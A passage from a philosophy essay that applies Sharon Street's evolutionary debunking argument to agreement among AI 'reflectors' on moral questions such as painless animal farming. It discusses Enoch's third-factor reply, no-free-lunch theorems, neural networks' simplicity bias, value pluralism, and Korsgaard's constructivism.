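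Street writes that the same dilemma could arise from any cause of our values that meets two conditions. The cause must influence our judgments enough that most of them would be doubtful if it distorts them, and there must be a scientific explanation of the judgments that is better than the explanation that they track the truth. Training seems to meet both conditions. It adjusts all of a reflector's weights, and we can explain that a reflector condemns cruelty because people wrote that cruelty is wrong and developers rewarded the same view.

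But training has a possible link to moral truth that natural selection lacked, because networks learn from human testimony. The reliability of their moral judgments then depends on the reliability of the human judgments they learned from. This defence fails where human writing leaves a question open and the inductive bias determines the answer. A preference for slowly changing functions has no obvious connection to whether it is wrong to kill a contented pig, so Street's argument applies most strongly to the reflectors' most original conclusions.

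Reflection may help less than one would hope. Street accepts that reasoning has greatly changed human values, but points out that people can examine a moral judgment only by relying on other judgments. If most of those are distorted, they are "contaminated tools". Condorcet's theorem roughly illustrates this. Someone who revises one judgment to match the majority of many related ones will probably make it more accurate if each of those is more likely right than wrong, and less accurate if each is more likely wrong.

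So the argument depends on how widespread the distortion is. If the controls show that the bias affects only unfamiliar questions, the reflector would still have many sound judgments to reason from. Even then, the bias could influence which familiar cases seem similar to an unfamiliar one.

### The third-factor reply

Realists can reply to Street without claiming that our ancestors detected moral truths. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) considers the hardest version of the problem to be explaining why our beliefs about what we should do correlate with independent truths. His solution is a third factor that accounts for both. If survival is at least somewhat good, then judgments that natural selection favoured because they promote survival will tend to be correct. Enoch describes this as a kind of pre-established harmony, since the beliefs and the truths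 match although neither produces the other.

The reply is easy to adapt to training. If helping people is good, post-training should push reflectors towards some correct judgments, because developers reward helpful answers. For an inductive bias, the third factor might be consistency. A network biased towards slowly changing functions will tend to give similar verdicts on cases it represents as similar, and many people think morality requires us to treat like cases alike.

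The usual objection is that the reply assumes the kind of moral claim that is in doubt. A developer could reward reflectors for increasing its profits, assume that its profits are good, and conclude that its training leads to moral truth. That argument has the same form as the reply, so the form alone can't distinguish a good training process from a bad one.

Realists can respond that nobody can defend any source of belief without relying on some beliefs. We check our eyesight by looking at things, for example. As *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* reports, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. This seems a good reason not to forbid every moral assumption, but some assumptions take much more for granted than others. Nearly everyone accepts that survival is usually good, but this doesn't settle whether painless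 farming is wrong. To conclude from a network's consistency that it is wrong, we would have to assume that the network groups the cases correctly, so that killing a contented pig really is more like killing a person than like picking a plant. People who disagree about farming mostly disagree about that assumption.

The third-factor reply may therefore justify people in keeping the confidence they already have in common moral judgments, but it doesn't make agreement caused by a bias new evidence on a disputed question.

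Enoch also argues separately that there are truths about what we should do. According to Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, the argument is that a person trying to make a difficult decision has to assume there is an answer to find, and this is enough to justify believing that such truths exist. Even if that is right, it only supports the existence of an answer, and the reflectors could all have missed it.

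### Every learner needs a bias

If a bias were always a reason to reject a conclusion, we would have to reject everything any learner concludes about unfamiliar cases, because all such conclusions depend on a bias. David Wolpert showed in 1996, in one of the "no free lunch" theorems, that every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. For example, suppose there are four cases and each is either wrong or permissible, which makes 16 possible moral codes. A learner sees the correct verdicts on three cases and predicts the fourth. For every code that makes its prediction correct, another code gives the same verdicts on those three cases and makes the prediction incorrect. Every method therefore succeeds on 8 codes and fails on 8.

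A learner can therefore do better than chance only if some codes are more likely than others and its bias favours the likely ones. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that deep networks meet this condition on real data. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces the data. Nearly all possible datasets are as disordered as random noise. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets can usually be compressed by far more than 20 bits, and networks favour patterns with short descriptions.

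The preference for simple solutions helps networks even on data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data about, for example, airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, yet small image networks still learned to make good predictions. The networks' preference for simple solutions could explain nearly all of this success. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3, an early language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and that this tendency was strongest in the larger versions.

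The biases of deep learning have a good record, but only in subjects where people could check the answers. The surviving biases suit the natural world because developers kept the designs that predicted well and dropped the others. Nobody has ever dropped a design because its moral verdicts turned out to be false, so the biases have not been selected for moral accuracy in the same way.

Mathematics is a closer comparison, because numbers don't cause anything that a network could observe. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a learner biased toward simple patterns would probably conclude that it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A calculation exposes this mistake, and proofs settle harder cases. Mathematicians can also count how often the simple guess holds up in a given field and trust it accordingly, but there is no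 such count for ethics.

Schechter describes a view on which every consistent mathematical theory is true of some part of mathematical reality. On the moral version, every coherent moral practice is correct about its own kind of wrongness, including one in which causing gratuitous suffering is wrong except on Tuesdays. This would almost guarantee success in both subjects. The nine reflectors would be right about farming, but so would any others that coherently said the opposite. That wouldn't help anyone decide what to eat, and realists like Enoch reject the view.

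A hypothetical example shows how much the record in other subjects might be worth. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that moral truth has the kind of structure that suits a network's bias. If it does, the bias gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, 50% of the time. The verdict is then correct with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 59%. This is slightly above chance, but the improvement comes entirely from our prior belief about the structure of ethics. We have learned from the nine reflectors only which answer their bias favours, which we could have learned equally well from one.

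### Is moral truth simple?

For the bias to be a good guide in ethics, moral truth would have to be simple in the same sense as the functions that networks prefer. Philosophers usually mean something different by a simple moral theory, namely that it has few basic values or duties. Utilitarianism is monist, meaning it recognizes one basic value. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross defended a pluralist alternative with seven basic duties: keeping promises, repairing wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself, and not harming others. Ross thought that no formula ranks these duties, so people have to judge which matters most in each case.

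Utilitarianism has fewer principles, but it may be harder for a network to compute. To compare two rescue plans, the network has to multiply the number of people by the chance of success. Sending a rescue boat to 20 people instead of 10 saves ten more lives if the rescue is certain to work, but only one more on average if it has a 10% chance. A weighted sum of the two features, which is about the easiest thing for a network to compute, can't capture this difference because it adds the same amount for the extra ten people in both cases. Teney and colleagues found that random networks that multiply activations together tend to compute more complex functions.

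| Theory | Basic principles | What a network would have to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1 | Products of probabilities, numbers of people and welfare |
| Seven duties with fixed weights | 7 | One weighted sum |
| Ross's own view | 7 | A sum whose weights change with the circumstances |

A simplicity bias might therefore push reflectors towards a fixed list of weighted duties, which both Ross and the utilitarians would reject. This is a conjecture, since large networks can multiply well enough and the bias could work differently when a reflector reasons in words. It might then favour theories that are short to state, which would help utilitarianism. A tester could study this with two planted codes, one using a weighted sum and the other a product. The codes should agree on every example the reflectors see, so that the reflectors' verdicts on new cases where the codes disagree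 show which kind they prefer.

Moral truth may also have no simple structure to find. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world". In a subject like geography, truths do support one another. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York. A learner can use these connections to fill gaps in its data and reject falsehoods.

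Pluralists about value doubt that ethics works this way. They think that honesty and loyalty, for example, are different values that can conflict, and that no common unit or general ranking rule settles every conflict. People can still have good reasons to put one first in a particular case. In 1978 David Wiggins and Bernard Williams, whom Queloz quotes, argued that looking for the "simplest theory" in ethics is nearly meaningless. Physicists can hope that a simple equation describes a hidden level of reality, but Wiggins and Williams thought our moral concerns had no such level beneath them.

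If they are right, reflection could mislead. Two conflicting beliefs about geography can't both be true, but a person may have a real duty to protect a friend and a real duty to tell the truth, even when it is impossible to do both. A reflector that removes the conflict by deciding that loyalty never mattered becomes more coherent but less accurate. Ten reflectors with the same bias toward tidy theories could all make this mistake. A tester can look for it by asking each reflector which considerations still count against its verdict.

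Pluralism is controversial, though, and evolution may have encouraged it. Street observes that the values people tend to hold look like a mishmash, and that much of the mix can be explained by how those values helped people reproduce. A utilitarian could say that ethics seems to contain many values only because natural selection gave us many separate concerns. A pluralist could reply that a single principle seems attractive only because some learners are biased toward simple theories. Each explanation weakens the evidence for the opposing view without supporting the view of the person who offers it.

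### If moral truth depends on the valuer

Everything so far has assumed that moral truth is independent of the reflectors. Constructivists think instead that it depends on what valuing beings are committed to, so a structure the reflectors share could be part of what makes their conclusion true.

Street's solution to her own dilemma is of this kind. On the constructivist view she sketches, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that they have that reason would survive in their own reflective equilibrium. Evolution can then explain our starting values without making it a matter of luck when our conclusions are true, because the truth about our reasons depends on those values. People can still be wrong. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that belief would not survive comparison with the rest of what they value.

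This helps the nine reflectors less than it may seem to. If they count as valuing beings at all, their agreement may show what they have reason to do, given what training led them to value. But people start from different values and could have different reasons. If a person asked a reflector to work out what follows from that person's own values, an inductive bias would be an ordinary source of error, since the reflector might extend those values in a way the person would reject.

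Christine Korsgaard offers a more ambitious version in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that a being that can step back from its impulses needs reasons to act on them, and finds those reasons in how it sees itself, for example as a parent or a citizen. She thinks anyone who values anything in this way must also value their own capacity to choose, and the same capacity in others. If the argument works, some moral truths follow from what it is to be an agent, and so hold for every agent. We would then expect reflectors to agree on those truths because they are all agents.

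A tester would still have to show that the cause is agency rather than an accident of engineering. Weight decay is clearly an accident, because a being could consider reasons and act on them without it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What the tester changes | If agency causes the agreement | If engineering causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture or optimizer, but not the ability to weigh reasons | Agreement remains | Agreement falls |
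| The ability to question and revise aims, but not the architecture | Agreement falls | Agreement remains |

These results wouldn't prove Korsgaard right. A realist also expects agreement to depend on good reasoning, and agents that have to live together might need the same rules whether or not moral claims are true. Constructivists therefore also need an argument that derives the conclusion from what it is to be an agent, and that people can check without appealing to neural networks. Korsgaard tries to give one for respecting other people, but it is much less obvious how to extend it to pigs, which may not be able to step back from their impulses.

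### Does the argument discredit human agreement too?

Street's argument was about people, so anyone who uses it against reflectors has to ask whether it also discredits human moral agreement. People share a brain design and an evolutionary history, and they can't change either one to see whether they would still agree. If a shared bias is enough to discredit the reflectors, it seems unfair to exempt ourselves.

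The two cases differ because reflectors learned from human text. They could therefore inherit any distortion that evolution introduced into human values, and they also have the biases of deep learning. A critic can also doubt the reflectors' verdicts on unfamiliar questions while relying on human moral judgments elsewhere. Vavova's worry about scepticism has much less force against this limited argument.

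Pain may be another exception. Street defines it as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop. If that is right, people in pain already have the attitude that, on Street's account, helps make the pain bad for them, so they don't need luck to judge correctly that it is bad. A reflector that has never felt anything would have to learn about that attitude from others. But this exception covers only the badness of pain for whoever feels it, and is little help with questions about painless killing.

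People and AI systems can have biases that favour opposite conclusions, which can make agreement among people more informative than agreement among AI systems. Suppose natural selection inclined people to care less about outsiders, while deep learning inclines AI systems to extend familiar judgments to similar cases. If both groups reflect separately and conclude that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours, the AI systems' bias may explain their answer, but the human bias can't explain why people reached a conclusion it works against. The people's agreement then deserves more weight, at least if they didn't all take the conclusion from the same culture.

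Without such a difference, the same standard should apply to both groups. Neither natural selection nor training has ever favored correct answers about whether deleting one of a thousand identical conscious programs is harmful. If nearly everyone agreed that the deletion was harmless, their agreement would need the same scrutiny as the reflectors'.
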